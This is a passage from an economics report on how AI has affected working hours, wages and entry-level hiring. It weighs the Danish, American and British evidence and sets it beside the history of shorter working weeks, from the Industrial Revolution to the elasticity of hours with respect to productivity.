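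If the burden of work rose more steeply with hours, the predicted increase in hours would be smaller. An income effect, in which better-off workers choose to work less, could also offset the increase, but there is little sign in workers' pay that they are better off. Differences between the countries may matter too, although the Danish result held both for teachers, whose pay is set by collective agreements, and for developers and marketers who negotiate individually.

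The two studies are easier to reconcile if the extra work is unpaid. An American diary would include an evening spent prompting a chatbot, but a Danish payroll record might not. In the model, however, people work longer for the same money only if their alternatives have become worse or if they mind the work less. Humlum and Vestergaard raise the second possibility, that some workers may accept unchanged wages because AI makes their jobs easier or more interesting.

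### Extra work that nobody ordered

A study of an American technology company with about 200 employees best describes how this can happen. Over eight months, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, observed staff in person two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 interviews with engineers, designers and others, according to TechRound. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

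In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Ranganathan and Ye report that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, "often without being asked to do so". Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that people attempted work that a colleague would previously have done or that nobody would have tried. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so their breaks began to disappear. They also did several things at once, such as reviewing code while an agent wrote more.

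Employees often enjoyed this at the time, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier and less able to disconnect from it. Ye worries that managers will come to expect the extra output, so that work employees took on out of enthusiasm becomes their normal workload. Engineers also had to help colleagues who had started programs with AI and could not finish them. Willison, who says the research ran from April to December 2025, recognized the pattern from his own programming and called the productivity boost "exhausting".

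The study usefully complements the Danish records because it came after coding agents arrived. But it covers only one company and doesn't compare it with a similar one that lacked the tools, and Ranganathan and Ye describe it as research in progress. They relied on observation and people's accounts of what had changed, and they give no figure for how much longer anyone worked. A small technology company with enthusiastic staff may also be unusual. Its employees could choose to take on a colleague's task, which a call-centre worker or a teacher often can't.

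Multitudes, a New Zealand company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, followed more than 500 developers over 15 months, as its founder Lauren Peate explains in Tech Waka Podcast's *27% More Productive or Just Working Weekends?* (2026). After their employers introduced AI tools, developers merged 27.2% more pull requests and made 19.6% more commits outside their normal hours. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* notes that the data do not prove AI was the cause. Peate bases her explanation on interviews in which developers described more pressure to get work done.

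The 19.6% is a rise in commits made outside normal hours. It does not measure overtime, because people using AI make more commits at every time of day. If all commits grew as fast as merged pull requests, the share made outside normal hours would have fallen slightly, for instance from 20% to 18.8%. An agent may also finish a task in the evening that a developer gave it at five o'clock. The rise is still a reason to look for longer hours. The smaller software company in the study by He and colleagues offers somewhat better evidence of them, because its developers were active on more days as well as outside normal hours.

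Some of the extra work is fixing faulty code. Nathen Harvey, who leads a Google research team that surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals, told Scientific American that teams using more AI are more likely to have to withdraw changes after release. A developer who saves time writing code can therefore create more work later for herself or a colleague.

### Unpaid time on enjoyable tasks

An employer might seem to get free labour when people work extra hours because they like the work. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, analyses jobs in which workers willingly spend unpaid time on some tasks. He models an "O-ring" job, in which one badly done task can spoil the whole product.

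Suppose an illustrator enjoys sketching and dislikes preparing files for the printer. Her employer can pay an hourly rate for the whole combination of tasks, or pay for a minimum number of hours on each and leave her free to add more. Gans shows that whenever both contracts can produce the same division of her time, the employer pays the same total wages, so if she chooses to add two hours of sketching, the employer does not get a discount.

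The contracts differ when the employer wants less sketching than the worker would do unpaid. Setting the paid minimum at zero would not stop her from sketching, but giving the task to an image generator would. Gans calls this a containment motive for automation, in addition to the usual motives of replacing labour and expanding output. An employer could therefore have a reason to automate the part of the job that people like best.

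Gans's model also shows why payroll records can mislead. Two jobs may use the same AI and have the same paid hours while the people in them work different amounts and divide their time differently. The unchanged hours in Denmark could therefore hide a longer day or, equally, a shorter one if AI took over tasks to which people used to give unpaid time. The model does not show how common either case is. A salary that prices the full combination of tasks removes the problem, but most salaried contracts probably are not that detailed.

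### Who says the day is getting shorter

In November 2026, 43% of British directors and senior managers said that AI had cut the time they spend working each day, as did 40% in the United States, 38% in Australia and 29% in France. Ingham (2026), in *AI has cut daily working time*, reports that the research firm Nielsen carried out the survey for monday.com, which sells work-management software and benefits if customers believe that such tools save time.

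The survey is nearly two years newer than the Danish records, so it may reflect better tools. It covered 1,701 leaders in seven countries, 350 of them in Britain, so the 43% has a margin of error of about five percentage points if the sample was random. The published results do not include how much shorter the day became, and a reduction of ten minutes would count the same as one of two hours.

Of the British managers, 60% spent less time on administration such as emails and status updates, but 44% spent more time and effort reviewing and guiding their teams' output. And 55% said that finding and testing worthwhile uses of AI took more effort than it saved. A manager could agree with all three statements and still have a shorter day, but most are unlikely to save much time.

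A small minority of Danish users spent some of the time they saved on extra breaks or leisure. A few employers, including Kirkness's startup, have shortened the whole week and credited AI. In the American diaries, hours rose less where workers had more bargaining power.

Directors also have more freedom than most people to stop when they have finished. Nielsen did not ask their staff, who may need permission to leave early. Of the same British leaders, 83% said speed of output had become more important in evaluating employees.

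## What AI has done to wages and hiring so far

When AI saves hours but employees get no time off, the gain can still reach them as higher pay. Their employer can also use it to employ fewer people, or keep it as profit. Average pay figures make these outcomes easy to confuse. Suppose two of the studio's ten illustrators are juniors on $800 a week and the other eight earn $1,300. If the juniors leave and the owner does not replace them, average pay rises from $1,200 to $1,300, although nobody has had a raise.

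### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by exposure to AI.

Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the records show no general loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

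The paper's headline figure rose from 13% to 16% to 19% over successive versions, which makes the shortfall seem to have grown faster than it did. The first two figures came from a statistical model that adjusts for changes at each firm, while the third is a simple comparison. The simple comparison already showed a 15% shortfall in July 2025, so the shortfall grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

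Employers opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. Since 2022, young workers in highly exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs, and their rate of leaving has fallen at least as much as that of their less exposed peers. British executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues also planned to make most of their cuts by hiring less. Most of the people who lose out are therefore applicants who were never hired, so they have no employer to bargain with and don't appear in layoff counts.

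The way people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic's data on requests to its chatbot Claude distinguish handing over a whole task from asking for help with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell furthest in occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks. In occupations where people mostly ask for help, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge gained through practice.

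The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young people's employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024 (interval −5.5 to +1.1). In ADP's records, the gap for the same period is 13.2 points. The ADP sample contains few very small firms and none that closed, so it may miss young people who found work at startups. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, first published in 2025 and since updated, compares occupations by how much their exposure has risen as AI has improved, and its estimate falls between the other two. From early 2023 to early 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% in the quarter of occupations where exposure rose most and grew by about 3% in the quarter where it rose least.

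Young people who miss out on an exposed job do not necessarily end up unemployed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, had warned of the highest rate in years. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase over time. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. Both studies count a graduate who works in a shop instead of an office as employed, even if she earns much less than she expected.

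### Other possible causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. To test other explanations, they repeated their comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, each time adjusting for another difference between the two groups.

| Difference allowed for | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least (ages 22–25) |
|---|---|
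| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Rising interest rates may not explain the gap, even though the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The occupations most sensitive to rates include construction work, which has little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020, so it may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt office jobs.

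Companies may also have hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. Over-hiring at technology firms alone does not explain the gap, because leaving those firms out hardly changed the result. Over-hiring in exposed jobs across all industries explains more of the earlier decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The fall had erased the earlier rise by November 2022. The remaining 17 points or so took relative employment below its 2018–19 level, which a correction of over-hiring does not explain.

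Weak junior hiring in AI-exposed jobs could, however, be part of a longer decline that began before ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues this from unemployment records. Remote work is one possible cause, since managers may find it harder to train beginners they rarely see. Using online profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. The ADP data do not support this, but Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was linked to remote work.

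Education makes the largest difference, but its effect is hard to interpret. If graduates are struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller estimate of 9.1 points is closer to the truth. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge taught at university, allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. The gap also appears in occupations where few workers have degrees, and there it extends to people up to age 30. This suggests that graduates' troubles don't fully explain it. With all three differences included, the remaining gap of 8 points is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

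A general shortage of new jobs hurts beginners too. *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026) reports that American job creation and labour force growth were both near zero over 2025. Such a period is harder on people leaving school or university than on people who already have jobs and can stay in them until hiring picks up.

The most direct challenge comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations but could also see which workplaces encouraged chatbot use. Those workplaces had not cut jobs or changed whom they hired compared with the rest, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest differences. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the decline should have been steeper where people used them most.

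American evidence points the other way. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment within firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. They identify adopters by job advertisements that ask for generative AI skills. Such firms may also be reorganizing their staff in other ways, and a firm whose employees use chatbots may never mention them in an advertisement. The Danish measure is better, but its records end in December 2024, before coding agents spread and while the American gap was still growing. A comparison between firms would also miss employers who stopped hiring juniors because they *expected* AI to do the work. AI has probably contributed to the American gap, particularly since 2025, but the evidence does not justify attributing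 the full 19% to AI.

### What has happened to pay

In the ADP records, any productivity gains from AI have not shown up in the remaining employees' base pay. It has changed similarly in occupations more and less exposed to AI, at every age. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay after inflation grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relationship with exposure. These comparisons avoid the problem of the studio's departing juniors, but they leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which are largest in the highly paid jobs most exposed to AI. Some employers may have shared gains in those forms.

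Pay can also look flat overall when AI raises it in some jobs and lowers it in others. If a tool takes over the routine part of a job, the people who remain do more expert work and may earn more. If it takes over the expert part, more people can do the job and pay may fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these effects may be cancelling out, or employers may be slow to change wages.

Software developers are the best test because AI has raised their output more clearly than most people's. After ChatGPT came out, pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, but the difference has since narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that firms hired fewer of the lower-paid beginners, which would raise the young developers' average pay even if no one got a raise. Unemployment among young American technology workers has risen above the rate for all technology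 workers, according to Goldman Sachs.

The number of job postings is a poor measure of demand for developers. AI makes postings easier to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton suggesting that employers now post more jobs they have less intention of filling.

The apparent pay premium for AI skills is also weak evidence that AI raises pay. Danish chatbot users already earned more than others before they had the tools, so ability or ambition probably explains their higher pay. If AI skills did raise pay, the same person would earn more after learning to use the tools. That increase would most likely come from changing jobs. Danish users moved into new occupations slightly more often than non-users, especially into IT support and office work, where employers do not insist on formal qualifications. If AI lets people do work that once required a qualification,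 its effect on pay may appear first among people who change jobs.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth where people use Claude most, with no detectable loss of jobs, and infer that firms are keeping the productivity gains by holding down wages. They put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary, so they seem to mean that pay is 6.7% lower than it would have been.

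This is hard to reconcile with the ADP records, where differences in pay are small. Apollo's estimated decline of 24.3% for service workers is so large that something other than AI probably held back pay in those occupations. The study also does not measure profit, and lower wages in an occupation cannot alone show that employers became more productive and kept the proceeds.

### What firms report, and who has profited

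Firms have widely adopted AI but see little effect so far on employment or on sales per employee, according to Humlum and Vestergaard's summary of a survey by Yotzov and colleagues. Executives do not describe a large gain that they are withholding from staff. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, likewise found that American firms' use of AI is widespread but shallow. Executives at these firms reported higher productivity and expected more, especially in finance and highly skilled services, but they perceived larger gains than were measured. Most of the gains seemed to come from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. In the studio, that would mean selling more illustrations instead of dismissing illustrators.

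Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use AI, with little result so far. Most have not yet used it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and have gained a great deal. Averages across all three groups will understate the gains a successful firm has to share with its workers, and a worker's chance of a raise or a shorter week may depend heavily on which kind of firm she works for.

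Shareholders have seen the clearest gains. According to Furman (2026), *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, seven companies central to the AI boom account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. But share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, and investors can be wrong. Companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings in 2026. In July, Alphabet, which owns Google, reported that its revenue had grown strongly but its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, had turned negative.

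### Why announced layoffs are weak evidence

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 4, 2026). The count depends on the reasons employers choose to give, and they have reasons to mention AI even where it did not replace anyone. By blaming AI, a company can present itself to investors as modern and avoid admitting that it hired too many people.

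Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, considers AI an excuse for many of the job cuts at large technology companies. An executive whose company had blamed AI told him the cuts were really "right-sizing" after hiring too many people. Mihov and Furman gave their views to the Chinese business news site Yicai in Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?").

Companies may also lay people off to pay for AI chips and data centres, even if AI does none of those people's work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, said in April that AI was replacing "the money for those roles", whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves. Such layoffs result from the AI boom but are not evidence that a tool has made anyone more productive.

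Challenger's monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI vary far more than the technology does. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, and for 1,265 in October, a 97% drop in five months. A few large announcements, or a change in which reasons for cuts companies think sound acceptable, could easily cause a drop that large.

But the count also misses much of what AI may be doing, because it leaves out hiring freezes and departing employees who aren't replaced, the channel that the ADP records point to. Using a model meant to include these effects, Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, more than twice the monthly average of announced layoffs. The bank's economists see weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In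 August they described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", and an October memo added finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

Goldman also estimates that construction jobs connected with data centres are 319,000 above trend since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff figure is a total of announcements, while the construction figure is an estimate of employment above trend. Electricians may earn more because of the boom, but their work on a data centre ends when the building is finished, and laid-off designers cannot easily move into these jobs.

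The November 2026 jobs report is weak evidence of how AI has affected hiring. American payrolls fell by 6,000, when forecasters had expected a rise of 90,000, and officials lowered their September and October figures by a combined 78,000. Hiring was clearly weak, but a monthly change of 6,000 is too small to distinguish from zero in a country with well over 100 million jobs, and the total does not separate AI from other causes. Specialized contractors working on commercial buildings added 8,800 jobs, probably in part because of data centres.

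### Productivity in the whole economy

American output per hour has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, according to Furman's calculations in July 2026. Over six and a half years, that is about 14.5%. People who worked 40 hours a week in 2019 and took the whole gain as time off, at the same pay, would now work just under 35. Furman thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point of the 14.5%, which would shorten a 40-hour week by 12 minutes.

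Other researchers also attribute most of the productivity growth to causes other than AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the improvement probably reflects causes that predate generative AI, and that effects on employment are small and mixed. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found that productivity grew faster in industries that use AI more, but that adoption explains little of the overall rise, most of which came from a small group of industries.

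Some economists were more optimistic early in the year. In February, Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* the view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 because firms were starting to benefit from earlier AI investment. In March, Alex Imas concluded in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI's gains were beginning to show, based on a large upward revision of the official figures. Mihov told Yicai in July that growth had since slowed. He also calculated that total factor productivity, which measures output relative to workers and equipment combined, had not contributed to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 and was falling in 2026. A few quarters of data, which officials may revise again, are too little to show which view is right.

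The AI boom can raise GDP and employment without raising productivity. In November, Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%. With the rise in share prices, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, the boom had added about 0.6% to GDP and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. These effects come from extra spending and would occur even if the data centres produced nothing useful. The effect on GDP is small because American companies import most of the equipment. Furman considers productivity separately and calls the signs of a gain from AI "debatable and not large".

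A gain of this size is also too small to show who received it. If AI has raised output per hour by 0.5% since 2019 and workers have received none of the gain, a labour share of 60% would have fallen only to 59.7%. Changes in energy prices, interest rates or the mix of industries could easily hide a fall that small or produce a similar one, and the same is true of average real wages. If Furman's estimate is roughly right, a large fall in the labour share today would therefore be a reason to look for causes other than AI.

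### How the forecasts are doing

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, argued in a 2024 article that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from AI (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). He predicted that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years. The total gain would be at most 0.7%, or about 17 minutes of a 40-hour week, which would leave even workers in a strong position little to bargain over.

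If Furman is right, AI has already delivered more than two-thirds of that ten-year total. The two figures are not fully comparable, because better equipment can raise output per hour without raising total factor productivity. Mihov's calculations also fit Acemoglu's view. But Acemoglu was judging the tools of 2024, before agents could write and test whole programs. His forecast now looks too low, though the national figures do not yet rule it out.

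Furman expects annual productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5%, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. A four-day week requires output per hour to grow by 25%, which would take 15 years at 1.5% and nine years at 2.5%. Workers would also have to receive the whole gain as time off, and so far there is no sign that they are receiving the part that comes from AI as either time off or higher pay.

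Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. Productivity would then be high enough for many people to work less, but the cut in hours would fall on those who could not find a job.

The shorter end of Amodei's range has passed without anything on the scale he predicted. In November 2026, Furman described the economy as already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment when the boom's extra spending arrived. Employment among young workers in exposed occupations is moving in the direction Amodei predicted, but more slowly. If the shortfall in the ADP data kept growing by four points every eleven months, it would reach just over a third by May 2030. That shortfall is measured against the jobs of less exposed young workers, not against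 the number of jobs that existed in 2025. Its growth may not stay steady, since AI systems are improving quickly and only a quarter of American workplaces used them at Goldman's latest count.

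## Working hours in earlier waves of automation

Workers in rich countries have already won a cut in hours about as large as moving from a five-day to a four-day week. *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (Huberman and Minns, 2005) puts the average working year in 14 countries at 2,750 hours in 1913 and 2,230 in 1929, a fall of 19%. But better machines have not always brought shorter hours. The working year grew longer in the early Industrial Revolution, and the American working week has hardly changed since about 1970.

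### Longer years in early industry

Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, used court records to estimate working hours in eighteenth-century England, because nobody had recorded how long the average person worked. Witnesses under oath often mentioned what they had been doing when they saw a crime. Voth treats these remarks as random samples of people's days, after adjusting for the times of day when witnesses were scarce. If 45% of witnesses were at work over a 16-hour waking day, for example, the average day contained 7 hours and 12 minutes of work.

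By this method, the working year grew from 2,576 hours in 1760 to 3,328 in 1800 and 3,356 in 1830. The increase from 1760 to 1830 was 780 hours, or 30%. Voth gives 23% as the most likely figure, apparently because he divides by the 1830 total. The margin of error for the increase runs from 138 to 1,422 hours, so it is much more certain that hours rose than how much they rose.

It is less clear that machines caused the increase in hours. In Voth's data, hours rose in farming, trade and services but stagnated or fell in manufacturing. These samples are very small. The working day in London stayed at around 11 hours, and the extra time came from Mondays and holidays that people had previously taken off. Most of the witnesses in Voth's data were men, and London women's paid hours seem to have risen only slightly. According to the Economic History Society's *How many days a year did people work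 in England*, most estimates of the English working year do not come from work records. However, *Unreal Wages?*, which uses the pay of men on annual contracts, also points to a longer working year during the Industrial Revolution than historians had assumed.

Voth calculates that consumption per person, adjusted for lost leisure, hardly changed between 1760 and 1830. If so, the loss of free time roughly cancelled out the gain in goods.

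In the United States, technology directly lengthened some working days. In the 1830s, artificial light helped mill owners in Lowell, Massachusetts, add about 15 minutes to the day, according to Whaples, an economic historian at Wake Forest University. The mill workers averaged about 74 hours a week. Weekly hours across American manufacturing fell slowly, from about 69 in 1830 to 60 in 1890. But people were leaving farms, where work was seasonal, for jobs that lasted all year. Whaples cites an estimate that annual hours across the economy rose by around 10% over the nineteenth century.

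### From 3,000 hours a year to fewer than 2,000

Records are much better after 1870. The table shows annual hours per worker from Huberman and Minns.

| | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |
| Britain | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
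| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 |
| Average of 14 countries | 3,131 | 2,750 | 2,230 | 2,132 | 1,874 | 1,627 |

The average working year almost halved. Part of the later fall reflects the growth of part-time work, because the figures up to 1938 cover only full-time production workers, while those from 1950 cover all workers. In Denmark, the two measures differ by 17 hours a year in 1950 and by 161 in 2000.

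Annual working hours in the United States, France and Germany have diverged since 1950. Between 1950 and 2000, they fell by 6% in the United States, 29% in France and 38% in Germany. In the more recent figures Baker used, the gap between Americans and Germans appears to have since widened from 415 hours a year to 470.

Europeans took much of their extra free time as holidays. In 1870, Germans had 13 days off a year besides their weekly rest day, and Americans had four. By 2000, Germans had 42.5 and Americans 20. Huberman and Minns calculate that days off account for 45% of the difference in annual hours between the two countries, the shorter German week for only about 5%, and differences in who has a job for the rest. The 22.5-day gap in days off is less than half of what an American would gain from having every Friday free.

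By 1940, eight hours a day and five days a week had become the typical American schedule, according to Our World in Data. Later reductions in working time came mostly as holidays, sick leave and earlier retirement. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, puts the average American week at just under 39 hours in 1970 and 38.5 in both 1980 and 2012.

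Schor, whose research supports much of the case for a four-day week, argued in 1992 that Americans' working week had grown substantially in the late twentieth century. Whaples writes that few economists accept her claim, because it relied on opinion surveys and unexplained corrections. Average weekly hours fell slightly between 1950 and 1988 among black and white men and women. But very long weeks became more common among well-educated men, a group that includes many of today's programmers.

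### What shortened the week

In a 1995 survey by Whaples, more than 80% of economic historians agreed that the workweek in American manufacturing had shortened before the Great Depression primarily because of economic growth and the higher wages it brought. About two-thirds rejected the view that unions were the primary cause. On this view, workers chose more free time as their pay rose, even though each hour off meant giving up more income.

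Unions had been campaigning for shorter hours since the 1820s. In 1884, a short-lived federation of unions set May 1, 1886 as the date from which workers across the country would work only eight hours a day. For someone on a ten-hour day, this was a 20% cut, the same as going from five days to four, and it led to the same argument about pay. Terence Powderly, who led the Knights of Labor, the fastest-growing union, thought that workers wanted shorter hours only if their daily pay stayed the same, and that employers would not or could not agree to that. Some strikers insisted on ten hours' pay for eight hours' work, while others would accept less. The strikes shortened the week for about 200,000 people, but the national campaign collapsed.

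Early laws limiting working hours had little effect. New Hampshire and Pennsylvania declared ten hours the legal working day in the late 1840s, but allowed employers and workers to agree on more. In 1874 Massachusetts passed the first enforceable limit, which applied only to women. By 1930, 84% of states had laws on maximum hours, but these covered only about 12% of employees. Whaples found that, after accounting for other influences, such laws made little difference to a city's average working week in 1919. Legislators may have acted only after hours had fallen.

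Whaples also used data on 274 American cities and 118 industries to study the years around the First World War, when the eight-hour day became standard. Rapid economic growth, which raised real wages by more than 18% between 1914 and 1919, explains about half of the fall in hours. A drop in immigration, which left employers with fewer newcomers willing to work very long weeks, explains another fifth. Growing union membership explains about a seventh. Electrification and government policy also contributed.

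These shares understate the influence of politics if government helped unions to grow. During the war, the federal government gave unions unprecedented support, and its labour board almost always awarded the eight-hour day in disputes over hours. Politics probably mattered more in Europe. Huberman and Minns found that before 1900, hours fell somewhat more in European countries where more men voted. They estimate that the Dutch week would have been about two hours shorter in 1880 if turnout had been 65%, as in France, instead of 20%, although this result is statistically weak. After the war, the new International Labour Organization promoted the eight-hour day as a common standard, and union membership and voting rights spread.

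### Ford, Kellogg and the 30-hour bill

By 1920, 32 large American establishments had a five-day week. Henry Ford adopted it in 1926 and was by far the largest employer to do so. In 1927, more than half of the roughly 400,000 Americans on a five-day week worked for him. Other employers questioned his motives and argued that shortening the week below about 48 hours no longer made workers more productive. Some employers now have a similar doubt about whether staff can do five days' work in four.

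The Depression then shortened the week because employers had too little work. By 1932 about half of them had cut hours, often to avoid dismissing more people. The average week in manufacturing fell from about 50 hours in 1929 to 34 in 1934. The cereal company Kellogg's replaced eight-hour shifts with six-hour ones, and the American Federation of Labor, the main union federation, called for a law setting a 30-hour week.

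The United States came close to adopting a 30-hour week in the spring of 1933, when the Senate passed a 30-hour bill by 53 votes to 30. President Roosevelt supported the idea at first but soon withdrew his backing. He was uneasy about a clause banning imports made by people who worked longer than 30 hours, and business leaders persuaded him that the law could be disastrous. He instead backed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which guaranteed workers the right to organize and led to separate hours codes for each industry. Around half of the employees under those codes had a 40-hour week, and nearly 40% had a longer one.

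The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 required employers in the industries it covered to pay one and a half times the normal rate for hours beyond 40 a week, but it too set no limit on hours. The Act cannot have brought the manufacturing week down to 40 hours, because the week was already shorter than that. It also did not stop the average from rising to about 44 hours during the Second World War, when demand was strong. By 1947 the average was back at 39, well below the 50 hours of the 1920s, even though jobs were plentiful again. Overtime pay, higher wages and stronger unions may all have helped to prevent a return to the longer week. The historians in Whaples's survey judged only the years before the Depression, so their answers do not settle how much the Act mattered.

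Employees at Kellogg's eventually gave up the shorter day. In 1946, after working longer hours during the war, 87% of the women and 71% of the men voted to go back to six-hour shifts. By 1957 only about a quarter of the staff, mostly women, still worked six hours, and in 1985 the last department voted for eight. Former employees told the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt in interviews that they had needed the money to buy consumer goods and keep up with their neighbours. Whaples warns that people tend to reinterpret their past so that their choices seem reasonable. Management also had a reason to prefer longer shifts, because health insurance costs the same for a six-hour employee as for an eight-hour one.

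### How much free time a productivity gain has bought

The long record makes it possible to estimate how much of a productivity gain people have usually taken as time off. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, found that hours per person have fallen by a little under 0.5% a year across rich countries for more than a century. As rough averages, they take productivity growth of 2% a year and a fall in hours of 0.4%. If hours change in proportion to productivity raised to the power −*ν*, then

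0.996 = 1.02^(−*ν*),

which gives a *ν* of about 0.2. In other words, the elasticity of hours with respect to productivity is about −0.2, so a 1% rise in output per hour goes with a 0.2% fall in hours. In Boppart and Krusell's model this happens because the income effect is slightly stronger than the substitution effect.

For a 40-hour week, the relation is

hours = 40 × *P*^(−0.2),

where *P* is output per hour relative to its starting level. A 25% gain, enough for a four-day week if workers took all of it as time off, makes *P* 1.25 and the week 38 hours and 15 minutes. The designer on $30 an hour would earn $37.50 and take home about $1,434 a week instead of $1,200. She would have an hour and three-quarters more free time, not a free Friday.

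Reaching a 32-hour week requires *P*^(−0.2) to equal 0.8, so output per hour (*P*) would have to rise to about 3.05 times its starting level. That would take 56 years at 2% growth a year, or 45 years at the 2.5% that Furman expects.

Studies that compare groups of workers usually find a weaker relation between wages and hours. Huberman and Minns found that for men between 1870 and 1900, a 10% rise in wages went with a working week about 1% shorter, an elasticity of −0.1. Whaples's comparison of American cities in 1919 gives an elasticity of −0.05 to −0.13.

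| Elasticity | A 40-hour week after a 25% gain | Rise in productivity needed for 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 39 h 7 min | 9.3-fold |
| −0.2 | 38 h 15 min | 3.05-fold |
| −1 (all of the gain taken as time off) | 32 h | 1.25-fold |

The difference between −0.1 and −0.2 may partly reflect laws and customs. The long-run trend includes changes that shortened the week everywhere, such as a new norm of eight hours a day, while a comparison of cities in the same year leaves them out. Boppart and Krusell argue that over a century or more institutions respond to what people want, so they need no separate explanation. But if unions and laws helped turn past growth into free time, and they are weaker now, −0.2 could be too optimistic for the United States.

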